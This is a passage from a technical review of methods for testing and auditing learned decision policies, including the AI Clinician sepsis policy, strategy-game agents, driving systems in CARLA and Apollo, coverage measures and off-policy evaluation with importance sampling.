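Later work has extended the idea. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) shows how to construct such comparisons automatically for planning problems. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applied five relations to five robot-control models in more than 11,000 simulated runs. Ordinary pass/fail checks were suited to judging whether the robot completed its task, while the relations revealed problems in how it moved. The researchers still had to tune the thresholds by hand. For language-model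 agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system. For example, two wordings of a request to book a meeting should lead to the same booking, whatever steps the agent takes.

### Inspecting the AI Clinician's recommendations

Experts can't always state their expectations in advance, and some objections occur to them only when they see a case. Ji and colleagues designed their trajectory inspection to find such cases. They used it to examine their replication of the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Its reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days.

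Ji and colleagues could not read the charts of all 20,090 admissions, so they selected cases in two ways. First, they looked for states where the policy preferred an action that clinicians had taken at most 1% of the time and that was much more aggressive than usual practice. Second, they ran five rollouts from each test patient's starting state and looked for starting states where the model predicted far better outcomes than the patients actually had.

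The heart-surgery patient described earlier came from the search for aggressive treatment. Her state appears 632 times in the training data, and its readings are mostly normal. Clinicians most often chose 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, which they did 161 times. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, a combination clinicians had chosen only 6 times.

All 6 of those patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment. The model therefore rated the aggressive treatment as better. But if the true survival rate were 92% with either treatment, all 6 patients would survive about 61% of the time (0.92⁶), so the difference is no evidence of a benefit.

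The search for surprising outcomes led to a patient who died although all five rollouts predicted he would survive. His notes showed advanced lung cancer, which the model's variables did not include and which fluids and vasopressors can't cure. His family and doctors had also agreed to stop aggressive treatment and keep him comfortable, but the policy's reward counted only survival.

Two patients can't show how common a problem is. One of the objections was that patients should come off vasopressors before they leave intensive care, so Ji and colleagues counted how often this didn't happen across the whole dataset. Among training records that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% of rollouts with the same ending. The 4.9% may be too high, because the data give only the highest dose in each four-hour period. A patient who came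 off the drug early in the last period would still appear to be on it.

### Four explanations of a mismatch

In ordinary software, a broken relation is a strong sign of a fault in the program, as *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes. A mismatch in a policy test is weaker evidence because it has four possible explanations: chance, a faulty generator, a mistaken expectation or a faulty policy. An analyst can check them in this order:

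1. **Chance.** Run the same test again with new random numbers, and decide beforehand how many mismatches will count as a failure. A mismatch that disappears was probably luck.
2. **The generator.** Run a policy whose results are already known, such as the clinicians' own, and compare the rollouts with the records. If they disagree, the generator is at fault whatever the tested policy does. The analyst should also ask whether the scenario could occur at all.
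3. **The expectation.** Describe the scenario to other experts without telling them what the policy did, and ask what they would do and why. If they disagree with one another, or mention a condition that the written expectation left out, the expectation needs revising.
4. **The policy.** If the mismatch survives these checks, change the suspected cause by itself in valid scenarios and see whether the policy's behaviour changes with it.

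Ji and colleagues used the check on the generator to investigate why so many rollouts ended early. They estimated both the clinicians' policy and the model of the patients from the same records, so rollouts of that policy should have lasted about as long as the recorded stays. The rollouts were shorter, which meant the problem was in the model. The records stopped after 20 steps, and the data preparation treated every stay still in progress as ending there. To match the total number of endings, the model had to predict too many at earlier steps.

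The explanations can also overlap. The policy gives a fixed recommendation for each state, so its recommendation to restart the heart-surgery patient's vasopressors didn't depend on any rollout and would have been the same each time the test was repeated. But the policy learned this consistent fault because six patients in the training data happened to survive. Repeating a test can rule out chance in the test itself, but not chance in the data the policy learned from.

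When a policy has learned from a faulty generator, as this one did, the analyst has to retrain the policy after correcting the generator.

### When the experts are wrong or disagree

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence of how often written expectations are mistaken. It adapts CheckList, a method for testing language software, to an agent that plays a strategy game called Tug-of-War. Each player buys buildings that produce troops to attack the opponent's bases. The agent looks two moves ahead using a learned model of the game. Users write rules that the agent's predictions should obey, and the software searches a recorded game for violations. A rule can concern a single predicted state, the change from one state to the next, or a symmetry, such as swapping the top and bottom halves of the map.

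One rule was that a base's health can never increase. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents, but in one game it lost, its predictions for a single enemy base broke this rule in 26,540 of 103,520 cases.

Lam and colleagues then gave seven graduate students a 30-minute tutorial and asked them to write their own rules. Of the 126 rules the students wrote, the researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 were wrong. About one rule in eight would therefore have led to false reports of faults in the agent. These students were new to the game, and people who know a domain well may make fewer mistakes. But the researchers could check every rule against how the game works, and medicine has no comparable set of rules to check against.

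Doctors disagree about what doses to give for sepsis. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, note that practice varies widely despite decades of research and international guidelines. If one doctor's habits define the permitted range, another competent doctor might fail the test. An analyst can ask several doctors separately and forbid only what nearly all of them reject. This reduces false alarms, but the range may be so wide that the test catches only extreme errors.

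There is also a serious argument for letting a policy depart from expert opinion altogether. Doctors who prescribe very different doses for the same patient can't all be choosing the best one. A policy is trained to improve on current care, and it would have little chance of doing so if it never left the range of what doctors already do. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma" in which a system's advice may lead to better outcomes on average but still be wrong for some patients, and doctors have no explanation to help them tell good advice from bad. Tests based on expert opinion could then reject the recommendations that make the system valuable.

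One reply is that a policy's advice usually has the least evidence behind it where it departs from practice. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely taken the policy's preferred action. Clinicians had taken that action an average of 6.4 times per state, and their usual action 154.5 times. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100 states, while the clinicians' usual action included none in 99. With only about six cases per state, the policy's choice may look best by chance.

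The argument for departing from expert opinion is also weak against some kinds of expectation. It applies best when experts expect a dose to stay within a permitted range, because that range depends on a view about the right dose. It doesn't give a policy any reason to change the dose with the bed number. It also doesn't justify the predicted discharges of patients on vasopressors, because the model was predicting when hospitals send patients home, and the records show that hospitals rarely send patients home while they are on vasopressors.

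When a departure passes all the checks, a randomised trial can show whether it helps patients. Good results on past records are not enough to show this. Festor and colleagues mention an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on such records but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

### Whether the results help people judge an agent

A well-designed test is of little use if people misread its results. The students in Lam and colleagues' study found real flaws, but there was no comparison group, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found as many by just watching the agent play.

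*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of showing people an agent's behavior. The agent moved through a small four-room world and had learned to reach its goal from one of the rooms. To show how it behaved elsewhere, the researchers paused a run, let a second policy steer the agent to an unfamiliar place, and then gave control back to the first policy. This guarantees that the agent can reach the state, which placing it there directly does not. Online participants watched ten videos of these runs, ten ordinary runs, or ten runs containing moments when the agent was most certain of its action.

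Participants then saw the agent start in a room where it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it did next.

| Videos shown | Picked the agent's real behaviour | Correctly predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Moments of high certainty | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Unfamiliar places | 36.4% | 69.0% |

Guessing would have given 33.3% in the first task, so the new videos did little more than keep people from doing worse than chance. The other two groups did far worse. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeds, and people who had seen only successful runs may well have chosen it. Each group in this task had ten people. In the second task, which had 17 to 21 people per group, the differences were not statistically significant. Frost and colleagues noticed that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation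 will do well everywhere.

A causal model can also supply explanations in words. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) drew a causal graph for an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, and fitted the graph's equations during the agent's training. When someone asks why the agent built supply depots and not barracks, the program compares the chain of effects from each action. The explanation might be that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

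The researchers divided 120 people equally among four conditions and asked them to predict the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. People who saw causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16. Those who saw only the game averaged 8.53, barely more than the 8 they would have scored by always answering "I don't know". People who saw a more detailed version of the explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than the average with no explanation.

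The explanations did not significantly affect how much people trusted the agent. This does not necessarily mean the explanations were bad, since a good explanation of a bad agent should lower trust. But the study measured whether people could predict the agent's actions, and someone can predict an action correctly without noticing that it is a mistake.

People's own reports are a poor measure of whether an explanation helped. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for patients described on a screen, in some cases after seeing a recommendation from the AI Clinician. The recommendations shifted the doctors' doses, but adding a list of the patient features that influenced the system made little difference. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

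Festor and colleagues tested whether doctors can recognise dangerous advice in a more realistic setting, a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose their doses, saw a recommendation, and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. The unsafe ones gave far too much or far too little of one or both drugs, and were designed to seem inappropriate to most clinicians. An independent panel of intensive care specialists validated the scenarios.

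The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior or second opinion and so probably would not have let the advice through. The unsafe doses were extreme, so Festor and colleagues warn that the study may overestimate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice. The physicians looked at the recommendation screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't spend more time on the explanations or go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong.

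An analyst can use these rates to estimate how much weight a single objection deserves. If one recommendation in ten is unsafe and physicians stop advice at the rates in this study, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and 261 of the 900 safe ones. Only 24% of their objections would be to unsafe advice. If the analyst counted only recommendations that two physicians stopped independently, the share would rise to about 48%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because doctors with similar training are likely to object to the same safe advice.

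## What coverage such testing achieves

A policy that passes every test can still fail in a scenario that the tests left out. Coverage describes how much the tests included, but a figure such as "90% coverage" means little until the analyst states what total it is 90% of. Four such totals matter when the scenarios come from a causal model.

| Coverage of | What the analyst counts | Example for a driving policy |
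|---|---|---|
| Values | The values of each variable that occur in at least one test | Some tests have rain and some do not |
| Combinations | The joint settings of two, three or more variables that occur | Some test has both rain and a dead brake light |
| Arrows | The arrows in the causal graph, and the missing arrows, that some test checks | Some test checks whether the brake light affects braking |
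| Probability | The share of the scenarios met in use that the tests represent | The tests represent the 99.9% of slowing cars whose lights work |

The same tests can have very different coverage under these measures. In the maze where the floor always matched the pill's position, ordinary runs include both floors and both pill positions, so they cover every value. But they include only two of the four combinations, and the other two are needed to reveal an agent that follows the floor. If floor and pill also match in every maze the agent will encounter in use, the same runs cover all of the probability.

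### Values and combinations

Suppose a scenario has ten features that can each be on or off. Two tests cover both values of every feature, one with everything off and one with everything on. Covering every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests, and each additional feature doubles that number.

Pairwise testing is a compromise between coverage and the number of tests. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker define it in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* as testing in which every possible pair of values occurs in at least one test. Ten two-valued features form 45 pairs with four settings each, and six tests can cover all 180 settings.

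| Test | Features switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each feature is on in three of the last five tests, and no two features are on in the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so any two features are both on in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each feature is also on in some test where the other is off. Both are off in test 1.

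These six tests miss many combinations of three features. Ten features form 120 sets of three (NIST tutorial, 2019), and each set has eight possible settings. The tests cover 660 of these 960 settings. For example, let A be rain, B darkness and J a dead brake light on the car ahead. A and B are on together only in tests 2 and 3, and J is off in both. A policy that fails only when all three are on would therefore pass every test.

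LogiGear Magazine prints a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten on/off features. The set could still miss a fault that depends on four features. Random tests also do fairly well. If each feature has an even chance of being on in each test, 13 random tests cover about 82% of the three-way combinations on average, and 1,000 almost certainly cover them all. Carefully designed sets therefore help most when each scenario takes a lot of time or effort to run, as on a physical robot. In a fast simulator, the analyst can draw each feature at random, independently of the others. If the draws are not independent, more runs may not help, as in the ordinary mazes.

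Testing a pair once also gives only weak evidence about a policy whose results depend on chance. If a policy fails in 20% of runs with rain and a dead light, a single run will miss the problem four times out of five. When a test fails, the cause may be unclear, because tests 2 to 6 each have six features on at once. The analyst then has to rerun the test, changing one feature at a time.

Many features can take more than two values. The analyst can divide the range into steps, as in the test of 72 launch angles in Breakout, but the step size is a matter of judgement. *Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) uses a score that needs no steps. The analyst turns each tested state into a point in a space of chosen features and places a bell curve on it. The score is the area or volume under the outline of all the curves, so a state close to an earlier one adds little. In the paper's one-dimensional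 example, states at 20 and 60 score about 2, and a third state at 25 raises the score to 2.595 instead of 3.

The analyst still has to choose the features and the width of the curves. If the curves in the example were twice as wide, the third state would raise the score only to about 2.32. If the analyst leaves out the brake light as a feature, two scenes that differ only in the light count as the same state.

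Another approach looks inside the policy by measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes an experiment with two networks that learned Mountain Car, a standard control task, in which high neuron coverage did not go with high reward. That result is only indirectly relevant, because coverage is meant to reveal faults and a test can do so even when the policy earns little reward. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists measures of which parts of the range of actions the tests elicit. Neither kind of measure shows which feature of the scene led to an action. The value of measuring which lines of code the tests run is disputed even for ordinary software, and *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) notes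 that earlier studies report only correlations.

### One agent, two success rates

An experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows how much an average result depends on which scenarios are tested. An agent has to collect a reward in a square room. They trained agent A with rewards anywhere in the room and agent B with rewards only in the southern quarter. Both agents did well in ordinary test runs, where the reward was also in the south. The analyst then moved the reward around the room and estimated success in each quarter from 1,000 such runs per agent.

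| Position of the reward | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| do(reward = north) | 98.5% | 23.0% |
| do(reward = east) | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| do(reward = west) | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| do(reward = south) | 98.8% | 98.6% |

The analyst can combine the four quarters into an overall success rate for any place where the agent might work:

P(success) = Σ_q P(reward in q) × P(success | do(reward = q))

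If the quarters are equally likely, agent B succeeds in 61% of runs. If 97% of rewards lie in the south and 1% in each other quarter, it succeeds in 97%. Both calculations use the same agent and the same four test results, so the difference comes only from the probabilities of the quarters, which have to be based on knowledge of where people will use the agent. The same formula can show how large a change the agent can tolerate. If the reward is always in either the south or the north, agent B's success rate falls to 90% once about 11% of rewards are in the north.

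In the second setting, ordinary runs therefore cover nearly all the probability but test only one of the four quarters. Testing every quarter reveals the weakness but doesn't show how often it will matter. Déletang and colleagues count an agent as generalising robustly only if it completes every task in the intended class. By that standard, agent B's 23% in the north matters more than any average.

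The success rate for each quarter is also an average. A rate of 50.7% in the east could mean that agent B collects about half the rewards everywhere in that quarter, or nearly all the rewards in one half of the quarter and almost none in the other. Some variation within the quarter is likely, because the agent's results get worse with distance from the south. Déletang and colleagues suggest dividing the room more finely to find out. This takes more runs. At 250 runs per area, four quarters need 1,000 runs, while 100 small squares need 25,000. The reweighting also assumes that when the agent is in use, rewards are spread within each quarter as they were in the tests.

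### What a clean record supports

The 3,000 vasopressor scenarios without a mismatch, which ruled out rates above 0.1%, are one case of a general rule. If a policy fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty:

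p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 100 tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%, and 1,000 rule out rates above 0.3%. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples, giving 30% for ten tests when the exact figure is 26%.

The tests must be independent draws from the same distribution. Running one scenario a thousand times with the same seed counts as one test. If the analyst retrains the policy after a failure, the policy may have adapted to the old scenarios, so passing all of them no longer supports the bound.

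The bound also applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Suppose a different policy passes 1,000 tests in the room, with 97% of rewards in the south. Its overall failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but only about ten of the tests had a reward in the north, so the failure rate there could be as high as 26%. If the analyst instead runs 250 tests in each quarter and sees no failures, the bound is about 1.2% for each quarter, at 95% confidence for each bound separately. To be 95% confident in all four bounds together, the analyst has to accept a bound of about 1.8% for each quarter.

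Testing can correctly bound a policy's failure rate and still miss a serious fault. The driving policy that follows the brake light fails only when a car slows with a dead light, which happens in 0.02% of runs. The policy has about a 55% chance of completing 3,000 ordinary runs without meeting such a car. The analyst would then conclude, correctly, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. An analyst who finds the fault by intervention can multiply the failure rate in that scenario by 0.02% to estimate how much the fault adds to the overall failure rate.

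### Whether a causal graph lets the tester skip variables

A causal graph can reduce the number of combinations to test by identifying features that have no effect on the outcome, but the tester can leave out only those that the policy cannot detect. If the policy observes a feature, it can give that feature an effect it would not otherwise have. If five of the ten features can be left out, 1,024 combinations shrink to 32.

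The brake light, for example, doesn't slow a car down, so a graph of the traffic alone has no path from the light to a collision. Once the policy is driving, its equation A = π(S, L) may add an arrow from the light to braking, which does affect collisions. A tester who left out the light as irrelevant would have missed the only test that could reveal this fault. Agents also responded to the floor in the maze, which did not change what the pill was worth, and to the number on the Amidar screen, which was no use to a player.

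A tester can safely leave out a feature that affects neither the outcome nor anything the policy observes. If the policy has a memory, its observations include those from earlier in the run. The tester can also leave out causes that act only through a variable the tests already set. For example, once a test sets the brake light to dark, it doesn't matter whether corrosion or a broken wire caused the failure. These rules may remove many variables for a policy that receives a few laboratory results, but they remove few for one that receives camera images, because almost anything in the scene may be visible.

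### Testing every arrow

Experts can use a graph to decide what to test. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes Causal Testing, a method developed for scientific simulations in which an expert draws a graph of the effects the system should have. *The Causal Testing Framework* (Foster, Clark and colleagues, 2025) presents software that turns this graph into tests. Each arrow becomes a test that the effect exists, and each missing arrow becomes a test that two variables are independent. The software's *causal_testing.testing.causal_test_adequacy* module measures coverage by how many of these arrows and independences a set of tests checks.

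The number of pairs of variables, and so of possible arrows between them, grows much more slowly than the number of combinations of their values. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. But one test per arrow may miss effects that depend on other variables. For example, a policy might brake 10 percentage points more often in rain by day and 10 points less often in rain by night. If day and night are equally common, the average effect of rain is zero, and a test that measures only the average would not detect that rain affects braking.

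Testing an arrow also requires enough runs. In *Causal Test Adequacy*, Foster, Wild and colleagues (2024) give an example from Covasim, a simulator of COVID-19 epidemics, in which more contacts between people should affect the number of infections. The test of this arrow failed with 50 runs and passed with 800, although the simulator had no known fault. To tell a real failure from a shortage of data, they draw 100 new samples from the recorded runs, estimate the effect in each, and check whether the estimates form something close to a bell curve, as they should with enough data. They measure the difference with kurtosis, which is zero for a perfect bell curve. It was 2.55 with 50 runs and 0.003 with 800.

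They then planted faults in three simulators to see whether this measure indicates how many faults a set of tests will find. The correlations had the expected signs but were weak, at 0.23 for values below zero and −0.168 for values above it. Some sets of tests had nearly perfect scores and still found few faults. One reason is that a test checking only whether an effect is positive will pass if a fault replaces addition with multiplication. The average score for all the Covasim tests settled after about 60 runs, far fewer than the contacts test needed, so an average can settle while an arrow still lacks data.

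### Reusing run data from a driving simulator

In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) applied Causal Testing to driving systems in CARLA, an open-source simulator. A run took about 13 minutes on average and sometimes more than two hours, so it made sense to use each one for several tests. They drew one causal graph based on the documentation and their own knowledge, and used the same runs to check three requirements.

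One requirement was that the model of car should not affect traffic infractions. The researchers tested four drivers, each in a Lincoln MKZ and a BMW Isetta. Two "privileged" drivers received data such as other road users' positions directly from the simulator. The other two used cameras and other sensors, and had learned from recordings of privileged drivers. This is imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, but the test works the same way. A run scores 1 without an infraction, 0.7 after running a red light and 0.5 after hitting a pedestrian.

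| Driver | Effect on the score of changing from the Lincoln to the BMW | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, trained | −0.111 | −0.131 to −0.092 |
| CARLA Garage, trained | −0.112 | −0.135 to −0.089 |
| TCP, privileged | +0.013 | 0.003 to 0.023 |
| CARLA Garage, privileged | +0.006 | −0.003 to 0.015 |

Both trained drivers had learned only in the Lincoln, and both did clearly worse in the BMW. Each infraction lowers the score by 0.3 to 0.5, so a fall of 0.11 corresponds to roughly 22 to 37 more infractions per 100 runs if the mix of infractions stays the same. When the researchers used only half the runs, so that no route appeared with both cars, the estimates were −0.115 and −0.102. An analyst could therefore have found the fault without running matched pairs of tests.

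Reused data can only test events that occur in them. The privileged drivers never hit a pedestrian, so the researchers couldn't use those drivers' runs to check the penalty for hitting one. Combinations of events mattered too, because the penalty for an infraction multiplies a score that also depends on how much of the route the car spent outside its lane. An analysis that ignored this reported two nonexistent errors in the penalties.

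The savings are also limited because runs of one driver show only how that driver behaves. Foster and colleagues therefore needed new runs for each of the four drivers. Scenarios are easier to reuse than results, but those that challenge one policy may not challenge another. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most methods tailor their tests to a single policy, and proposes using a set of policies to choose scenarios.

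### Counting new causal patterns

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Causal-Fuzzer, a fuzzer that learns its causal graph from the test runs. A fuzzer is a program that keeps altering test inputs and builds on the useful ones. The researchers applied it in a simulator to Apollo 7.0, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

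For each moment of a run, the program records 39 yes-or-no variables. Thirty-two each show whether another vehicle is in a particular area around the car, out to 50 metres. Five describe the car's action: speeding up, slowing down, turning left, turning right or carrying on. The last two record whether the car or another vehicle caused a collision. An algorithm then fits a graph with arrows from the scene to the action, and from both to collisions. If the run produces a sufficiently new pattern of arrows, the program can keep the scenario and build on it. It also estimates which vehicles have the most influence and changes those more often, although half the time it makes changes at random.

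Tang and colleagues compared it with random testing and two existing tools, AV-Fuzzer and DoppelTest. Each method had two ten-hour runs on each of four road situations. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Violations found | Distinct scene–action patterns | Distinct scene–action–violation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 111.1 | 5.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 132.6 | 6.8 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 150.1 | 5.5 |
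| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 183.3 | 12.9 |

Tang and colleagues report a 134% gain in the diversity of violations over the best existing method. That figure compares their result in the last column with DoppelTest's 5.5, but AV-Fuzzer did better than DoppelTest, and the gain over AV-Fuzzer is about 91%. The 98.4 that the abstract describes as a measure of diversity is the number of violations, many of which share the same pattern.

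Methods with higher coverage did not always find more failures. On a straight two-way road, random testing found the most scene–action patterns, 181 compared with Causal-Fuzzer's 155.5, but only 7 violations compared with 110. Removing parts of Causal-Fuzzer gave similar results. When it chose at random which vehicles to change, it still found 178.5 scene–action patterns, but violations fell to 52.6. The pattern counts also favour Causal-Fuzzer somewhat, because it was the only method designed to increase them.

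These counts don't show how much remains untested. With 32 areas and five actions, there are 160 possible arrows from scene to action and about 10⁴⁸ possible patterns of arrows. Most of these patterns presumably can't occur, but nobody knows how many can, so the coverage of 183 patterns can't be given as a percentage. The arrows are also uncertain, because the algorithm assumes linear relationships and continuous noise, while the variables can only be yes or no.

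Another weakness of a learned graph is that it describes what the system does, including its faults, as Foster and colleagues point out in the CARLA study. For the agent that followed the floor, a correctly learned graph would contain an arrow from floor to direction. The arrow would count towards coverage, and only an expectation written by a person would show that it was a mistake.

### Variables missing from the model

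All of these measures depend on a chosen list of variables. Causal-Fuzzer's 39 variables don't include brake lights, so it cannot count a dead brake light as a new pattern. If a list omits brake lights, a set of tests can cover every value, combination and arrow without ever varying the lights.

A variable that is in the graph but not in the records is a smaller problem. CARLA doesn't normally log how many pedestrians and vehicles are on the road, and these counts affect both a trip's simulated duration and the time the computer needs to simulate it. Foster and colleagues tested whether a newer version of CARLA ran more slowly. They used route length as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study and shares no causes with the outcome. They could then estimate the computing time per simulated second without the missing counts, by dividing the route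 length's effect on computing time by its effect on simulated time. For one driver, this estimate rose from 4.47 seconds in the older version to 6.83 in the newer one. When the researchers modified the software to record the counts, they got 4.52 and 6.68. Ignoring the counts altogether gave almost the same figures as recording them, so this case shows that the method can work but not that it was needed.

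A variable missing from the graph itself may affect the results without any such warning. One of the privileged drivers did slightly better in the BMW, which was unexpected because it had not been trained in either car. The researchers looked at the scenarios and found that a run sometimes began with the car already committing an infraction, for example just in front of a red light. This happened less often to the BMW because it is smaller. The starting position was not in the graph, and the researchers noticed the omission only because a test failed where they expected no effect.

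An analyst can search a simulator for such variables by holding every listed variable fixed and letting everything else vary. If the policy's behaviour changes by more than its own randomness explains, something outside the list is influencing it. This test cannot find a variable that the simulator lacks or holds constant. If the simulator's bulbs never fail, for example, the analyst has to learn about the dead brake light from someone who knows about cars or from a record of real traffic.

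## Comparison with standard policy auditing

A standard audit judges a policy on unaltered cases. The auditor can average the policy's reward over episodes not used in training, estimate from logs how well the policy would have performed, or check its decisions in recorded cases against a list of rules.

Held-out reward is the simplest of these when the auditor can run the policy. The auditor starts it from new positions with new random seeds and averages the results. This exposes a policy that has only memorised its training episodes, but not one that relies on a shortcut that works just as well in the new episodes, as following the floor did in the ordinary mazes.

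In a hospital, an auditor can set aside some patients' records before training, but those records show only how the patients did under the treatments their doctors chose. The auditor therefore needs off-policy evaluation.

### Weighted importance sampling

A standard method of off-policy evaluation gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the tested policy chooses action a in state s, and π_b(a | s) the probability that the doctors do, which the auditor usually estimates from the records. A patient's weight is the product of the ratios of these probabilities over all the recorded decisions:

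wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

If Gᵢ is the total reward in patient i's record, the weighted importance sampling estimate of the policy's value is

V = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Suppose the policy always recommends one dose in each state, and doctors choose that dose half the time. Each agreement doubles a patient's weight, and one disagreement reduces it to zero. A patient whose three decisions all agree with the policy has a weight of 2³ = 8, and one whose ten decisions all agree has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the records contain 128 patients of the first kind and one of the second, that one patient carries half of the total weight. If the other 128 all survived, the estimated survival rate is 100% if that patient also survived and 50% if not.

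Auditors measure this problem with the effective sample size, which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) defines as

n_e = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

In the example, the 129 patients provide only about as much information as four equally weighted patients would. Each of the support bot's weights contains only one ratio because each logged case involves a single choice, whereas in intensive care the ratios multiply over days of treatment.

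In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that an average of only 25 of the 3,855 sepsis patients in their test set had a weight above zero under the learned policy, which left little data for evaluating it. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

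More recent policies have the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients for a policy built on a language model. One patient carried two thirds of the total weight, even though Lee et al. had capped the ratio at each step. They also use a fitted model to evaluate their policies, and the effective sample size does not measure that model's reliability.

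The few patients who count towards an estimate may also be unusual. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. The estimate for this policy used only patients who had received neither, and they were less ill than the rest.

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded rewards. When Gottesman and colleagues used unweighted methods, some estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Dividing also biases the estimate in small samples, but *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) notes that the estimate approaches the right answer as the data grow.

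Auditors can make the estimate less variable, but the methods for doing so change what it measures. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) caps each patient's weight, so the weights no longer fully correct for the difference between the policy's choices and the doctors'. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes softening the policy, so that it takes its recommended action with probability 1 − ε and the remaining ε is shared among the other actions. More patients then count toward the estimate, but the estimate is for the softened policy, which sometimes takes an action other than the recommended one.

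### Fitted values and misleading graphs

Another option, called fitted Q-evaluation, is to fit a model that predicts the policy's future reward from the patient's state and the action taken. Doubly robust methods combine such predictions with importance weights. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) explains that the combination reduces the variance but still depends on the effective sample size.

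Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, gives an example of what can go wrong with a fitted model. The policies chose drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, and the records covered 44,894 patients in South Korea. The effective sample size was about 94 patients (0.21%), so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which estimated that the learned policy outperformed the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

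The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee used admission data to predict each patient's disability and early worsening, removed the predicted part from the reward, and repeated the analysis. The advantage fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Even the original advantage was about 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients.

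Rhee attributes the original result to confounding within the reward. But subtracting an amount fixed at admission from the reward changes every policy's true score equally, so it can't change the true difference between two given policies. The drop may reflect errors in the fitted model, although Rhee also trained a new policy for the new reward. In either case, the very low p-value did not make the original result reliable.

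Some audits use a simpler check, plotting the death rate against the gap between the dose the doctors gave and the dose the policy recommended. If deaths are lowest where the gap is zero, following the policy seems to save lives. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that chose at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will look good on this plot.

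### The case for using records

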